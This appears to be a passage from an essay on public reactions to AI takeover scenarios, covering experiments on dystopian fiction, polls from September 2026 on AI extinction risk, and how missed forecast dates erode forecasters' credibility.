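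Dystopian fiction can also make people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, as Jones and Paris (2018) found in the three experiments reported in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*. The stories did not reduce people's trust in politics or their sense that they could influence it, as many had assumed they would, which counts against the idea that grim stories simply leave audiences feeling helpless. The genre they studied is closer to *The Hunger Games* than to *AI 2027*, and justifying violence in a survey is very different from committing it. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of judging a takeover story by how strongly it moves people to act.

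### Polls around September 2026

If coverage changes opinions, a wave as large as the one in September 2026 should affect opinion polls. Three American polls from that month measured different things.

Public First interviewed 2,064 adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September, within a week of Coxon's posts. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Headlines such as The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) are based on the sum of these figures, 63%. The headline is accurate, but "moderate risk" could mean 5% to one respondent and 40% to another. Without the moderate group, the total is 37%. In the same poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development, so at least 11% of respondents favoured a pause without seeing even a significant risk of extinction.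 They may have been thinking about jobs, or have considered a smaller risk enough to justify a pause.

From 16 to 18 September, YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but even more worried that people would use AI to harm others. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, and most preferred to slow it down. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found 73% concerned about a potential threat to human survival, but more worry about people misusing AI than about AI itself. If talk of extinction pushed other dangers out of people's minds, the effect should have shown in the weeks after Coxon's resignation, yet people still worried more about misuse. CBS News also reports that people who expect AI to take jobs are gloomier about it in other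 respects, so the worries tend to go together.

These polls can't show how much opinion changed in September, because each was run only once, with its own wording. Two series repeat a question, but both seem to stop just before the wave.

Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* repeats the list question and gets a more striking result. The share of respondents who named AI among three likely causes of extinction was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the summer of 2026. The question doesn't mention AI, so respondents aren't just agreeing with the pollster's suggestion. But the sample is only about 300 people from a survey website, who don't represent the US public well, and the Observatory puts little weight on the exact figure. If the last two surveys each had 300 respondents, the 10-point rise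 has a margin of error of about 7 points. Awareness probably did go up, but it's uncertain how fast.

*AI 2027*, the 80,000 Hours video and Yudkowsky and Soares's book all came out between the readings of April 2024 and December 2025. So did several generations of better AI models, which people could try. The Observatory attributes the latest rise to faster progress and what it calls the "rogue AI summer", including the media attention it received. A series with one reading every year or so can't separate these causes.

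YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers from 2023 and 2026, apparently collected before the September coverage. Concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. The amount of coverage does not explain this well, because Allaham and colleagues found that right-leaning outlets wrote about existential risk slightly more often than left-leaning ones. Political loyalty may explain it better, since a Republican administration has been promoting AI, so the same story may reach both groups but change only liberals' opinions.

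### When a predicted date passes

When a scenario gives dates, the public can see if it was wrong, and people who remember a false alarm may ignore the next warning. How much a missed date damages credibility depends on how the audience first heard the forecast.

Suppose a reader thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be well informed or an alarmist. The forecaster gives a 30% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, roughly the figure from the corrected timelines model. If the forecaster is well informed, the chance that no superhuman coder appears by then is 70%. If the forecaster is an alarmist, the reader puts the true chance of one at 5%, so the chance that none appears is 95%. If 2027 ends without one, the reader's confidence that the forecaster is well informed should fall only slightly, from 50% to 0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.95), or about 42%.

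If a retelling turned the forecast into near certainty, so that the reader heard "90%", the reader's confidence in the forecaster should fall after the same uneventful year to 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.95), which is less than 10%. The forecaster made the same statement as before and got nothing wrong, but loses much of the reader's trust because someone else removed a hedge. The starting numbers are invented, and real people don't calculate like this. Even so, a retelling that cuts the caveats to give a scenario more force can hardly avoid making it less credible after an uneventful year.

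Forecasters can cause the same damage themselves. The *AI 2027* team risked this by keeping 2027 in the title when its median forecasts were later. Kokotajlo has since moved his dates later and then earlier again. Changing a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice, but someone who hears only the dates may conclude that he is making them up.

Calling a scenario fiction protects it from being discredited when its dates pass, since nobody expects a novel to come true on time. But readers also don't give fiction credit for being right. Kokotajlo's record with "What 2026 Looks Like" won over at least one Zhihu user, which a short story could not have done. A warning with no date can't be discredited by a missed date either, but it gives governments no idea how quickly they need to act.

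None of the experiments above followed an audience after a predicted date had passed without the event, so the size of the loss is unknown. Researchers could measure it at the end of 2027. Many people will remember the title better than the plot, and some saw headlines that wrongly put the destruction of humanity in that year. To learn how those people judge the next warning, researchers would have to ask them before 2028 what they think the scenario predicted.
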